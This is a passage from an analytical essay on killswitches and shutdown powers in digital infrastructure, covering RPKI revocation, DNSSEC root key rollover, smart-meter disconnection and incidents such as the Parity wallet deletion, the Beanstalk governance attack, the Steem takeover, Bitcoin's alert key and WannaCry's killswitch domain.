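The root key is therefore stored in tamper-resistant devices at several sites, and staff need smartcards from safe-deposit boxes to activate the devices. If all the devices became inaccessible, restoring the backup would take five of the seven people who hold shares of a recovery key, so losing any three of them would make recovery impossible.

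### How RPKI and BGPsec certify routes

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP by itself does not check whether an announcement is true, so a network can announce another network's block and attract the traffic meant for it, as a Pakistani network did to YouTube in 2008. Routers also prefer the most specific route available, so they follow a false announcement for part of a block over the true announcement for the whole.

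The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) adds certificates that follow the allocation of internet addresses. Five regional registries, roughly one per continent, certify the blocks they allocate to internet providers and national registries, which certify the smaller blocks they pass on. The holder of a block can then publish a route origin authorisation, a signed statement naming the network allowed to announce that block. Other networks download these authorisations and compare them with the announcements they receive.

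RPKI checks only where a route starts. BGPsec builds on it by having each network along the path sign the announcement before passing it on, which prevents a network from falsely advertising a shorter path through itself.

Authorities need to be able to revoke certificates, because keys get stolen and addresses change hands. But revoking one certificate also invalidates everything issued under it. Goldberg and Forrest (2014), in *Implications of Security Enhancements and Interventions for Core Internet Infrastructure*, describe DNSSEC and RPKI as hierarchies added to a decentralised design. These hierarchies prevent important kinds of attack, but they also give those near the top a point of control that the older internet lacked.

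### What a misbehaving registry could do

RPKI's designers assumed that the authorities were honest and that the attackers were elsewhere on the network. *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (Cooper, Heilman and colleagues, 2013) instead examines what would happen if an authority made a mistake, an attacker broke into it, or a government coerced it.

They compare the holder of an address block to a tenant whose landlord can evict at will. A network that loses its RPKI certificate can seek a replacement only from authorities higher up the same branch, one of which may have revoked the original, whereas a website that loses its certificate can apply to any other web certificate authority.

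Cooper and colleagues found that the risk of collateral damage offers little protection against an authority that wants to disable a particular authorisation. In one of their examples, Sprint, an American telecoms company, could do so by revoking the certificate of the provider above the authorisation, but four other authorisations would also fail, and their holders would complain. An authority can avoid this by replacing the certificate with one that omits just enough addresses to invalidate only the target authorisation. The change does not appear on the public list of revoked certificates, and observers may struggle to tell it from routine maintenance.

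The hierarchy also crosses borders. A model of full deployment, based on routing data and allocation records, estimates which countries' networks would depend on which certificates. In the model, the North American registry could disable authorisations in Europe and the Middle East through the certificate it issues to Sprint, and the European registry, which operates under Dutch law, could do the same in Asia and the Americas. One certificate held by the American company Level 3 covered networks in Russia, China, Taiwan and France, among other places. The analysis relied on a model because the real system then held only about 1,200 to 1,400 authorisations, less than 1% of the number expected.

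A year later, *From the Consent of the Routed* (Heilman, Cooper et al., 2014) presented tools that detect and display changes that can take addresses offline. The tools cannot stop a registry from making such changes, but they make a quiet takedown harder to deny.

### When a missing record cuts off a network

Losing an authorisation does not always cut a network off. Suppose a hospital runs its own network on 1,024 addresses inside a block of 4,096 that belongs to its internet provider. The hospital and the provider have each published an authorisation, and then the hospital's disappears. Other networks use three rules to classify the hospital's route.

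- The route is valid if an authorisation matches both the addresses and the network announcing them.
- It is unknown if no authorisation covers the addresses at all.
- It is invalid if some authorisation covers the addresses but none matches the announcement.

The effect on traffic depends on how the route is classified and how strictly other networks treat invalid routes. Cooper and colleagues compare a strict policy, under which routers never use an invalid route, with a lenient one, under which they use it only when there is no valid route to the same address block.

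| Authorisations that remain | Hospital's route | Strict network | Lenient network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own | Valid | Uses the route | Uses the route |
| None covering the hospital | Unknown | Uses the route | Uses the route |
| Only the provider's | Invalid | Drops the route | Uses the route if it has no valid one |

The hospital therefore loses contact with strict networks only in the last case, where its provider's record survives. The rule that causes this exists to stop hijackers. Once the hospital's record is gone, a router cannot accept its announcement and refuse one from a hijacker who announces part of the provider's block, because in both cases an unlisted network is announcing addresses inside a certified block.

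A broad revocation may therefore do less harm than a narrow one. If the registry revoked the provider's certificate, it would remove both authorisations. Unless a record higher up still covered the two routes, they would become unknown, and other networks would keep using them. Removing only the hospital's authorisation would harm the hospital more.

A new RPKI record can do as much harm as a missing one. If neither the hospital nor the provider had used RPKI before, and the provider then published an authorisation for its whole address block, the hospital's route would change from unknown to invalid. Cooper and colleagues treat this mainly as a mistake that large early adopters could make, but a hostile authority could do it on purpose, even to a network that had never used RPKI.

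Strict networks are better protected from hijackers than lenient ones, but more exposed to the registries. Even a lenient network can lose its connection to the hospital if all its neighbours are strict, because no route to the hospital then reaches it.

A brief fault can also become a lasting one. Many authorities keep their records on servers that other networks reach over the internet. If a provider's server is inside its own address block, a strict network that judges the route to that block invalid will drop it and be unable to download the correction. In 2013, somebody had to repair this by hand, and there was no recommended procedure.

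### Could one state switch off another?

Rothenberger and colleagues assume a powerful adversary, most likely a government engaged in cyberwarfare, that wants to disable some or all of another party's internet access. It might steal private keys, tamper with the servers that publish certificates, corrupt answers in transit to a resolver or overload the equipment. A government might also use the law to pressure operators in its own territory. Canada could obtain the keys of .ca this way, and the United States could obtain those of the root.

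The analyses also raise concerns about registries and registrars that hold keys for their customers. This spares each network the difficult job of managing its own keys, but anyone who breaks into the registry or registrar can act as any of its customers, however carefully those customers protect their own systems.

They propose five measures for comparing attacks. Impact is the share of internet communications that an attack blocks, visibility is how easily monitors can detect it, and recoverability is how long the network takes to recover. Precision and effectiveness describe how well the attacker controls where the damage falls:

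precision = impact inside the target area ÷ total impact

effectiveness = impact inside the target area ÷ greatest possible impact there

If an attack on a country with ten million connections cuts off six million of them and two million abroad, its precision is 75% and its effectiveness is 60%. The same measures apply to ordinary government shutdowns. Cameroon's shutdown became less precise when it spread to a neighbouring country. Satellite internet makes any national shutdown less effective, which probably explains why Access Now counted 14 shutdowns aimed at satellite services in 2025, up from four in 2024.

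The root key is poorly suited to attacking a single country. Replacing it would disrupt users of signature-checking resolvers everywhere, including in the attacker's own country, and many operators would notice. A false fingerprint for the target country's top-level domain would be more precise, but it would affect only names under that domain, and organisations in most countries also use .com and other international endings.

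Recovery could be slow. If someone stole the root's key signing key, the procedures of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the root, call for an interim replacement within 48 hours. Rothenberger and colleagues give the root's recovery time as "up to 48 hours" in their abstract but as more than 48 hours in their comparison of attacks. The longer figure is more realistic because resolvers must still install the new key after it is published. Some need an administrator to add it, and others may keep old root records for two days. ICANN explains that resolvers following the standard procedure for automatic updates must observe a new key for 30 days before trusting it. Rothenberger and colleagues estimate recovery at more than 24 hours for a top-level domain, less than 24 for a single domain and less than 48 for the keys behind BGPsec.

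These conclusions assume that every network uses DNSSEC and BGPsec and cannot fall back on the unprotected versions, which was far from true in 2017. Operators had signed about 87.5% of top-level domains, but resolvers checked the signatures on only 12.6% of queries, so a false fingerprint would have affected at most about one lookup in eight. Only 6.3% of the IPv4 address blocks that networks announced had an authorisation in RPKI. These figures are nine years old. Exposure grows with adoption, because more resolvers reject bad signatures and because a lost authorisation is more likely to leave behind a wider one that makes the route invalid.

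Rothenberger and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an adversary strong enough to attack the secure systems could also hijack routes or forge answers in the insecure ones. That may be so, but such attacks were possible before anyone issued a certificate, so they are little help in judging whether certificates create a new switch. The attacker's job is also harder when only some networks check certificates, because cutting a country off from all of them would take two kinds of attack. Networks that drop invalid routes resist many hijacks but are exposed to manipulated certificates. A registry can't switch off networks that ignore certificates, so an attacker would have to hijack them instead.

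Falling back is not entirely the victim's choice, though. A country's internet providers could stop checking signatures to keep domain names working at home, but its routes to the rest of the world depend on foreign networks. The operators of those networks would have to relax their own rules without being sure who was telling the truth.

The claim that remote killswitches are feasible therefore holds if these protocols are fully adopted, and partly holds for today's strict networks, as the hospital's case shows. It overstates what revocation alone would do to a country whose routes would mostly become unknown.

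Neither paper establishes how likely an attack is. Rothenberger and colleagues leave out the attacker's costs because they see no way to measure them precisely, yet they conclude that "the risk of such an attack is high". Their analysis supports only the conclusion that an attack is possible and that repairs could take days. The cross-border shutdowns of 2025 offer a little evidence about what attackers choose in practice. The methods listed for wartime shutdowns do not include manipulated certificates, but an army already bombing a country has no need to be discreet. A government that wanted to avoid blame might choose differently, and a subtle manipulation might never appear on Access Now's list.

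### Replacing the root key

The DNSSEC root key has changed only once, in October 2018, and ICANN planned the second change for 11 October 2026. These changes are routine maintenance, but they carry the same danger as an attack. Once the new key starts signing the root, a signature-checking resolver without it cannot verify anything, and all its lookups fail.

ICANN therefore replaces the root key slowly. According to IANA's official schedule, *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the new key was to be first published on 11 January 2025, and resolvers that update automatically were to begin trusting it on 10 February. It was due to start signing the root 20 months later. Slides from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, give 11 January 2027 as the date for revoking the old key.

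The 2018 key change caused a few disruptions that better preparation could have prevented, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. ICANN had planned to repeat it every three years, but the pandemic and an upgrade of the signing hardware delayed the next one. In July 2026, ICANN said that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes resolvers that do not report, which may well be older and less carefully maintained.

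The long overlap also gives the root's operators a spare key, because resolvers trust both. If someone stole one key, the operators could sign with the other immediately, provided the same break-in had not exposed both. Keeping a trusted spare permanently would avoid the 30-day wait that makes an emergency replacement awkward.

### The off switch in smart meters

Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who controls the off switch?*, also propose spare keys as one of the remedies for electricity meters that a supplier can switch off remotely. Britain was then planning to replace 47 million meters, according to the blog post that announced the paper (Light Blue Touchpaper, *Who controls the off switch?*, 2010). Suppliers wanted the remote switch mainly for customers who did not pay. Moving such a customer to a prepayment meter could take a court order and a home visit, but with a smart meter the supplier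 would just send a message. The switch could also enforce rolling power cuts when electricity was scarce.

Britain had six large electricity suppliers and three main meter makers, but the government intended to send all meter communications through one central system. Anderson and Fuloria imagine an attacker who takes over that system, orders every meter to disconnect and then changes the meters' cryptographic keys. With the keys changed, the meters would reject the supplier's command to reconnect, so electricians and householders would have to bypass them by hand. Some homes would be without power for weeks, people would die of cold or electrocution, and replacing the meters would take years.

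The attacker in this scenario takes control of the switch and blocks the restart. The attacker could be a hostile state, terrorists, environmental activists, extortionists or a disgruntled former employee, but Anderson and Fuloria do not estimate how likely any of them is to try or succeed. They were also analysing a design that the industry had not yet settled, so the scenario is a warning about an architecture and provides little evidence about the meters now in British homes.

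They compare the problem to the command of nuclear weapons. Military planners fear that an enemy will kill the people who can authorise a launch, so they arrange for authority to pass to successors or to combinations of junior officers. Meters need a similar arrangement for switching the power back on.

One proposal for shared control would store the keys of all six suppliers in every electricity meter. If an attacker stole one supplier's key, its customers could sign up with another supplier, which could use its own key to restore their power. But an attacker with any one of the keys could then take over any company's meters. Requiring two companies, or one company and the regulator, to act together would prevent this, but one slow or unwilling party could then delay the recovery.

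A backup key would stay offline in a vault and override the everyday key if someone stole it. Microsoft used this arrangement for Windows updates. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that the meter maker's backup key might come out of a bank vault only after the energy regulator had applied to a court. This would protect the key from hackers and probably from most insiders, but waiting for a court hearing would delay restoring power to millions of homes. Someone must also guard the last key in the chain, and Anderson and Fuloria admit that neither the manufacturers nor the regulator may want the liability.

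A rate limit restricts how many meters one key can affect in a day. Anderson and Fuloria suggest that the regulator's equipment might normally allow only a few thousand customers a day to move to another supplier's control. At 5,000 a day, a thief would need 800 days to take over four million meters, but so would an honest supplier rescuing four million disconnected customers. The regulator would therefore have to lift the limit in an emergency, and the power to lift it would need as much protection as the switch.

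The paper recommends 14 days' notice before a meter moves to prepayment, which would expose a mass attack before anyone lost power. This delay is harmless when the purpose is to collect debts, but unworkable when the grid is about to fail and the operator has to shed load within minutes.

A local override gives the householder some control. Many prepayment meters already had a button that released about 20 kWh of emergency credit, enough to run an ordinary British home for two or three days. An unlimited override would defeat the attack completely, but it would also let anyone avoid paying, which is what suppliers wanted the switch to prevent.

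Anderson and Fuloria also question whether the grid needs compulsory disconnection to manage demand. A supplier short of power could instead raise the price from 15p to 150p per kWh for two hours and let customers or their home batteries respond. Removing the disconnection command would leave an attacker much less to exploit. But a false instruction to charge a very high tariff would quickly use up a prepaying customer's credit and cut off the supply, and a faulty or malicious software update could disable the meter. Suppliers still needed to be able to send updates because they were installing the meters before the specification was finished.

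## Cases in which a hostile or unauthorised party gained a shutdown power

On 6 November 2017, a stranger disabled 587 cryptocurrency wallets, possibly by accident, by taking control of a program they all depended on and deleting it. The owners had no way to switch the wallets back on. The incident closely resembled Anderson and Fuloria's hypothetical attack on electricity meters.

### Parity's wallets

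Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, gave away a program for multisig wallets. Putting the whole program into each wallet would have made wallets more expensive to create, so Parity split it. The law firm Proskauer (2017) describes the result as a lightweight "stub" contract for each wallet and one much heavier library contract whose code all the wallets used.

When a wallet's owners wanted to make a payment, their stub called the library, whose code then ran on the stub's own records, including its list of owners and its threshold. Destefanis, Bracciali and colleagues explain in *Smart Contracts Vulnerabilities* that the library was also a complete, working wallet. It had its own owner setting, which Parity had left blank. This caused no trouble in daily use because each customer's wallet checked only its own list of owners.

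The program made the first person to set up an unclaimed wallet its owner. This rule was reasonable for a customer with a new wallet, but it also applied to the library, which had been unclaimed since Parity installed it on 20 July. In November a GitHub user known only as devops199 became the library's owner and then deleted its code using a function that lets owners retire their wallets. In the GitHub thread where devops199 reported this, *anyone can kill your contract*, another participant noticed that the library's required number of signatures was zero.

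One blank setting affected so many people because every stub had the library's address fixed in its code. A wallet's owners could not switch it to another copy, even if they all agreed. Wallets depended on the same library no matter how many signatures they required to spend money, so one stranger could disable them all. The retirement function was a killswitch for a single wallet, but in the library it disabled hundreds of wallets, with no way to restart them.

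Parity reported that the wallets still held 513,774 ether, as quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017). That was worth about $170 million at the following week's price. Fortune (2017) reported that early estimates had ranged from $150 million to $280 million.

Parity had built the replacement library in a hurry and installed it on 20 July, the day after thieves used a different flaw to take about $32 million from its wallets. Its developers changed as little of the original code as possible because other people had already audited it. This was normally a sensible precaution, but it kept a retirement function that a shared library did not need.

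Parity could have prevented the loss by claiming ownership of the library. The previous library had a similar flaw, but nobody could exploit it this way because Parity's developers had already claimed it. In August 2017 a GitHub contributor called 3esmit recommended doing the same with the new one. Naked Security reports that Parity treated the advice as a "convenience enhancement" and postponed the change until a regular update.

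Devops199 wrote "I accidentally killed it". Kosta Popov, whose company Cappasity had about $1 million in one of the frozen wallets, studied devops199's transactions and concluded that the deletion was deliberate. The records show what devops199 did but not why. The deletion was unauthorised either way, since none of the wallets' owners had given a stranger power over them. Devops199 made no obvious profit, and comparing an attacker's costs and gains is of little use here because curiosity is enough of a motive when capturing a switch costs almost nothing.

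Parity stopped people from creating new multisig wallets and commissioned another security audit, but neither step helped those who had lost access. According to Proskauer, the only complete remedy was a hard fork to restore the library. The firm also thought users would struggle to win damages, because they had accepted a free, open-source program whose licence disclaimed liability.

In December 2017 the company published four versions of a proposal that would let the creator of a deleted contract install new code at its old address. Hacking Distributed (2017), a blog on the security of such systems, pointed out that the new code could differ from the old. The proposal would therefore have let the creator of any contract with a self-destruct function, or a thief with the creator's key, delete a contract that people trusted and put a dishonest one in its place.

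Restarting the wallets needed the agreement of most of the network, even though one person had been able to stop them. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error that Froze $360 Million* reports that ether holders voted against a later proposal to restore only the wallet library, in a corrected form. Parity had $98 million of its own money in the frozen wallets, but Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH* reports its announcement that it would not try to recover the money by splitting Ethereum. The network had accepted a split in 2016 to reverse the theft from The DAO, but it would not do so for Parity.

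### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Nobody had given the outsider at Parity any authority, whereas the attacker at Beanstalk, a stablecoin protocol, obtained authority under the protocol's own rules and held it for a single transaction.

Beanstalk's depositors could vote on changes to its program. Proposals normally went through a set voting process, but the security firm Halborn explains that an emergency proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect after 24 hours. Such a rule is meant to let developers repair a flaw in a contract that holds other people's money before a thief finds it.

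On 17 April 2022 an attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, and approved a proposal that transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. The attacker repaid the loan within the same transaction. *SoK* puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

Beanstalk gave voting power to anyone who deposited suitable assets, so the attacker's deposit increased the total number of votes. If the existing depositors had *E* votes and the attacker added *x*, the attacker's share was *x* / (*x* + *E*). To reach two-thirds, the attacker therefore needed twice as many votes as all the other depositors combined. That requirement would deter most buyers, but the attacker met it by borrowing the money through a flash loan.

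The 24-hour wait did not help because it ran from the submission of the proposal. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* reproduces part of the emergency procedure, which compared the current time with the proposal's timestamp. Depositors had a day to read the proposal, but the votes that would pass it did not exist until the last moment, so anyone who checked the count before then would have seen nothing alarming. The attacker also presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, and some of the money went to a Ukrainian donation address, so a depositor would have had to read the code to recognise the danger.

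According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the central fault was that the procedure measured voting power at the moment it ran. A delay after the vote would have outlasted the loan, and counting votes as of an earlier date would have excluded those gained with it.

The emergency procedure also gave voters more power than a shutdown requires. Beanstalk was built from replaceable modules, and a successful vote could add or remove them, so an emergency majority could do anything new code could do. Rescuers might well need that power to repair a flaw. However, if the emergency vote could only have paused the protocol, the attacker could have used the billion dollars to stop Beanstalk but not to take money from it. The attacker wanted the assets and had no apparent interest in a shutdown. Beanstalk is therefore strong evidence about emergency powers in general, but weaker evidence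 about switches that can only stop things.

Omniscia, a firm that had audited Beanstalk, blamed a governance flaw that flash loans could exploit and said the code in use differed from the code it had examined. Beanstalk's developers called this account inaccurate, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. Auditors could have missed the flaw even if the code had been the same, because every part of the procedure worked as programmed.

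The developers then shut Beanstalk down with a separate switch held by a group of keyholders. They could not have used it during the theft, because the attacker took everything in a single Ethereum transaction, which nobody can interrupt once it starts running. Beanstalk reopened in August 2022 with a multisig in charge of changes to the program. This removed the danger from flash loans but gave attackers a reason to target the signers.

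### The takeover of Steem

Steem is a social media blockchain. Its best-known application, Steemit, resembles Reddit but pays authors in the chain's currency, STEEM. Holders who stake their coins can vote for the validators, a system called delegated proof of stake. The 20 candidates with the most votes take turns producing blocks, along with one from a rotating list of runners-up. A change to the chain's rules needs 17 approvals.

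Through these approvals, validators on such chains can freeze accounts and even reverse confirmed transactions. In November 2018, 16 of the 21 validators of EOSIO, a chain with a similar system, replaced an account's private key to settle a dispute about who owned the account. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*, therefore define a takeover as control of enough validators to pass a proposal. Anyone with that control can use every killswitch that the validators can operate.

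The dispute at Steem concerned coins that its founding company, Steemit Inc., had issued to itself at the start. They made up about 20% of the supply, and the company had promised never to vote with them. In early 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the TRON blockchain, bought the company and the coins. He wanted to bring Steem's users into TRON's network, and he had not repeated the promise.

In February 2020, Steem's validators changed the software to freeze five accounts connected with Steemit Inc., so that they could neither transfer coins freely nor vote for validators. On 2 March, newcomers replaced all 20 elected validators within one hour and immediately lifted the freeze. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, call this the first real takeover of a decentralised blockchain by centralised capital.

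#### Where the votes came from

Sun's own coins could not vote during the freeze, and the votes that ended it came largely from exchanges. Customers often leave the STEEM they buy on an exchange in accounts the exchange controls, and the exchange can stake those coins and vote with them. The Block's *Tron takeover?* quotes a community member who accused exchanges of using customers' deposits in this way. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called it a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges gave customers convenience in return for their votes.

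The exchanges were Binance, Huobi and Poloniex. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes, but by then Sun's coins were free to vote.

Customers also took on a risk without agreeing to it. Steem returns staked coins in 13 weekly instalments, so an exchange that had staked its customers' deposits could not repay them promptly if many asked to withdraw at once. None of this necessarily broke Steem's rules, but customers had deposited their coins to trade or store them and had not authorised anyone to use them to replace the validators.

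The freeze had blocked only one source of votes. The validators who imposed it could still lose their seats in an election, and only about half of the coins on Steem, EOSIO and TRON had been used in validator elections. Participation on Steem rose sharply in March 2020 as idle coins were used to vote.

#### Why all 20 validators lost their seats

Steem's voting rule gave the attackers a more complete victory than their share of the votes would suggest. Each holder can vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carries the full weight of the holder's stake. If one bloc has 51 million coins and its opponents have 49 million, the bloc can give 51 million votes to each of 20 candidates. No rival can get more than 49 million, so the bloc wins all 20 elected seats with 51% of the votes.

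TRON, Sun's own chain, instead requires voters to divide their weight among the candidates they support. If Steem had done the same, the opponents could have concentrated their votes on four candidates, because four refusals among the 20 elected validators leave only 16 approvals, one short of the 17 needed. To prevail, the bloc would have had to elect 17 candidates, each with more votes than any of those four. That would have required more than 17/4 times the opponents' stake, or about 81% of all the votes.

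These figures assume that opponents coordinate perfectly. Li and colleagues reach a more general result by treating a takeover as a game between an attacker and voters who cooperate against it. They find that the chains they studied resist takeover far less well than the best possible design would. Real voters prefer different candidates and seldom agree on a list in advance, which gives an advantage to an attacker who directs all of a bloc's votes to the same 20 names.

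A comparison with EOSIO suggests that how coin holders actually vote matters as well as the rules. In December 2021 EOSIO's founding company, Block.one, planned to transfer its pre-mined coins, about 6% of the supply, to another company. The leading validators adopted a change that stopped Block.one from controlling the coins, and no takeover followed. Li and colleagues attribute this to EOSIO's greater resistance. EOSIO let holders vote for 30 candidates at full weight, just as Steem did, and needed only 15 of 21 approvals, so these rules do not explain the difference. EOSIO did give more weight to holders who had voted recently, which encouraged them to keep voting. But Block.one's stake was also less than a third as large as Sun's, and no exchanges helped it. We cannot tell from a single comparison which of these differences mattered most.

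#### What the voting records show

Li, Xu and their co-authors reconstructed five years of holdings and votes from the Steem blockchain. Its records omit the changing rate at which coins become voting power, so the researchers had to estimate it. Holders can also appoint proxies, who can appoint further proxies, so the researchers had to follow each chain to its end to find out who decided the vote.

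To identify the votes behind the takeover, researchers looked for accounts that suddenly began voting after a long absence. They then grouped accounts that had changed their choices at the same time and in the same way. Such patterns are good evidence of coordination but do not prove common ownership, since separate people can follow the same instructions.

Before the takeover, from August 2018 to February 2020, no single voter could influence more than about a fifth of Steem's validator seats. Afterwards, one voter dominated nearly all of them for months. Differences in method cannot explain a change this large. Although 20 validators had been replaced by 20 others, the shutdown power now had close to a single holder.

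The original validators gave up the contest, copied the chain and launched the copy as Hive on 20 March 2020. Hive kept Steem's history but excluded the pre-mined coins. Sun had gained control of Steem's rules by capturing its validators, but he could not force anyone to keep using Steem. Li and colleagues find that Hive was more decentralised than Steem was after the takeover, but less so than Steem had been before it.

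Steem may also have become less reliable. From the split until the end of March 2021, Hive produced 136,544 more blocks than Steem, a difference of about 360 a day, or 1.25% of the 28,800 that each chain was supposed to produce daily. Li and his co-authors suggest that Steem's validators were missing their turns more often, as one would expect after experienced operators leave. A shortfall this small would hardly affect users, but it is a useful sign of how well operators were maintaining their machines.

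#### The seizure in May

On 20 May 2020, Steem's new validators adopted another change that took about 23.6 million STEEM, worth around $5 million, from 64 accounts. Many of the owners had opposed the takeover, and some were by then active on Hive. Someone with access to the receiving account then sent the coins to the exchange Bittrex with a message asking it to return them to their owners.

The February freeze is harder to judge. Sun had bought the coins, and the validators disabled them before he had voted with any. His supporters could reasonably say that a small group had used its emergency power against the largest holder. The validators could reply that the coins had always come with a promise not to vote, that everybody else had relied on this promise, and that the sale did not cancel it. I would find the validators' case stronger if the freeze had only enforced the promise, but it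 also restricted transfers.

The seizure went much further, because it took coins that people had bought or earned and that had never been subject to any promise. The new validators already had the power to do this, since 17 approvals could change any account. The old validators had shown how effective that power was when they froze five accounts in February, and they lost it to their opponents about a week later.

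### Bitcoin's alert key

In August 2010 someone exploited an arithmetic error in the software of Bitcoin, the first blockchain, to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the design allows no more than 21 million. Developers released a fix within hours, but they had no quick way to warn the people running the software. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, therefore added an alert system.

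The holder of a private key could sign an alert, which the network's computers, called nodes, would check and pass on to one another. Users would then see a warning. An alert could also put a node into "safe mode", in which it rejected other programs' requests to handle money. This would have stopped an exchange's payment system, for example, but not the blockchain itself. A node's operator could override safe mode with a setting.

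Nakamoto regarded the deliberate killswitch in Bitcoin as temporary and removed it in December 2010, after about four months. From then on, an alert was supposed only to display a warning.

Several people came to hold copies of the key used to sign alerts, which made it more likely that one of them would be available in an emergency. But any one copy was enough to send an alert, so each additional copy increased the risk of theft. A signed alert also did not show which holder had sent it. If a developer left the project, the others could not take back the copy. They could only replace the key in everybody's software, and many people were slow to update.

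Bitcoin developers began retiring the alert system in 2016. They removed it from new versions of the software and sent older nodes a final alert meant to override any later one. In July 2018 they published the key, along with several previously undisclosed weaknesses. In one of these, older software did not properly limit the alerts it stored, so anyone with the key could have crashed a node by sending enough alerts to exhaust its memory. The system had therefore contained an accidental killswitch, which node operators had no setting to turn off, for years after Nakamoto removed the deliberate one.

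Bitcoin's developers recognised the key as an exposure, but there is no public record of a hostile person using it, so this is not a known case of capture. Publishing the key was a sound way to end the uncertainty about who had it, because nobody has reason to trust a signature that anyone can produce. Publication left a risk for people still running old versions and for other cryptocurrencies that had copied Bitcoin's code without changing the key.

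### Attempts that nobody records

The published cases do not show how often people try to capture such powers or how often they succeed. *SoK*, the most systematic collection for DAOs, contains 28 incidents drawn from papers, audits, news articles, blog posts, tweets and conversations with experts. It could include only attempts that somebody noticed and told others about.

Some failed attempts are known because they were publicly visible. In early 2022 Justin Sun apparently borrowed a large amount of MakerDAO's governance token, then returned it without voting after others noticed. In November 2023 an attacker bought tokens of Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment protocol, and proposed to take over its remaining assets, but narrowly lost the vote.

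A second attacker at Indexed Finance bought more tokens and would probably have won a vote. However, the protocol's supporters had already proposed moving the assets to a contract that nobody controlled, which would have locked them away permanently. Voting on that proposal would finish first, and the attacker had bought tokens too late to influence it. In effect, the supporters had threatened to use an irreversible killswitch. The two sides then negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The incident would look very small in a list of losses, but it nearly destroyed everything the organisation still had.

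Other attempts fail without leaving a trace. If a bridge owner offers money to a member of the ferry council and she refuses, there may be nothing to find unless she reports it. Even public attempts can escape attention. Before stealing from Synthetify, a protocol on the Solana blockchain, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone was watching. Nobody else voted on any of them. If the attacker had stopped there, the collection would not include Synthetify.

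Only four of the 28 incidents involve bribery, while 14 involve attackers using tokens they owned or borrowed. Bribery may be rare, but it is also much easier to hide. Researchers have built prototypes of "dark DAOs", programs that let people sell their votes without anyone else being able to tell. *SoK* identifies none in use, but this is only weak evidence that none exist, since a dark DAO that worked properly would go undetected.

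Voters can fail to notice that their own votes have been recorded incorrectly. From 30 April to 19 August 2021, a fault in Tally, a popular website for DAO voting, turned votes against proposals into votes in favour. The fault was accidental, and *SoK* reports finding no evidence that it changed a result. But the incorrect votes were on a public blockchain for almost four months before anyone discovered the cause.

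Sabotage is harder to recognise than theft, which leaves a missing sum and victims who want it back. If a bribed council halts a network for a day, outsiders see an outage, and the council can say it was being careful. The incident may then be recorded as a false alarm or a technical fault. Parity's case was destructive but not a theft, and it became famous because $170 million was visibly stuck and devops199 announced what had happened.

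None of these cases involves someone secretly buying a killswitch to stop a network. Such attacks may well be rare, since a halt releases no money. But the records would look much the same if several had happened and the killswitch holders had described the halts as precautions.

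## Cases in which a shutdown was blocked, evaded or no longer possible

Failed shutdowns leave better records than secret captures of a killswitch, because the harm continues after somebody has tried to end it. Sometimes an opponent deliberately defeats the switch. At Steem, newcomers replaced the validators who had imposed a freeze and lifted it within the hour. Other shutdowns failed without interference, because the designers had left a gap or the power to shut down had expired. Extra signers or spare capacity can help against a deliberate opponent, but not when the switch has already stopped working.

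### WannaCry and the flooded web address

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows, encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded payment in bitcoin. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

On each new computer, the worm first tried to contact a long web address of apparently random letters and numbers, and shut down only if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found it in the code that afternoon and registered it for about $10. He wanted to count the infected computers, which would now contact a server he controlled, and only learned afterwards that he had stopped the worm.

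The worm's creators have never explained the check. Hutchins suspected that it was meant to detect researchers, who often run malicious software on closed test systems that answer every web request. An answer from an address that did not exist would indicate that the worm was running on such a system. The creators may instead have wanted a way to stop the worm themselves. Either way, the check was a killswitch that anyone could trigger by buying the domain name, as its first buyer did.

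Hutchins then had to keep the address working, because WannaCry checked it on each new computer it reached and stopped only if it got a response. If his server went down, the worm would start encrypting files again. The European rule for remote-controlled machines requires the opposite behavior, that they stop when the signal is lost.

Within days, people who controlled networks of hijacked routers and cameras were flooding the address with traffic. They had no known connection with whoever wrote the worm and no obvious way to collect the ransoms, so they may only have wanted to cause trouble. Hutchins and his colleagues kept the address up by moving it to a service that answered from stored copies and could absorb far more traffic than an ordinary server.

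Attackers tried to block the killswitch signal deliberately, but failed because the defenders had more capacity. Some organisations blocked it by accident. Their security software treated the killswitch address as malicious and stopped their own computers from contacting it, which left those computers unprotected. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to advise network managers to let the traffic through. The killswitch also did not help people whose files the worm had already encrypted.

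Altered versions of WannaCry appeared within days. Some checked a different address, which researchers also registered. Another had no check, but luckily its encryption component was damaged, so it spread without locking anyone's files. Anyone able to edit a program can remove its killswitch, and Hutchins could stop only the copies that still checked the address he had registered.

### The DAO's abandoned freeze

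The ferry companies' validators could ignore a halt message for the same reason. Ethereum's developers faced that problem in June 2016, when they asked the network's operators to freeze the money stolen from The DAO.

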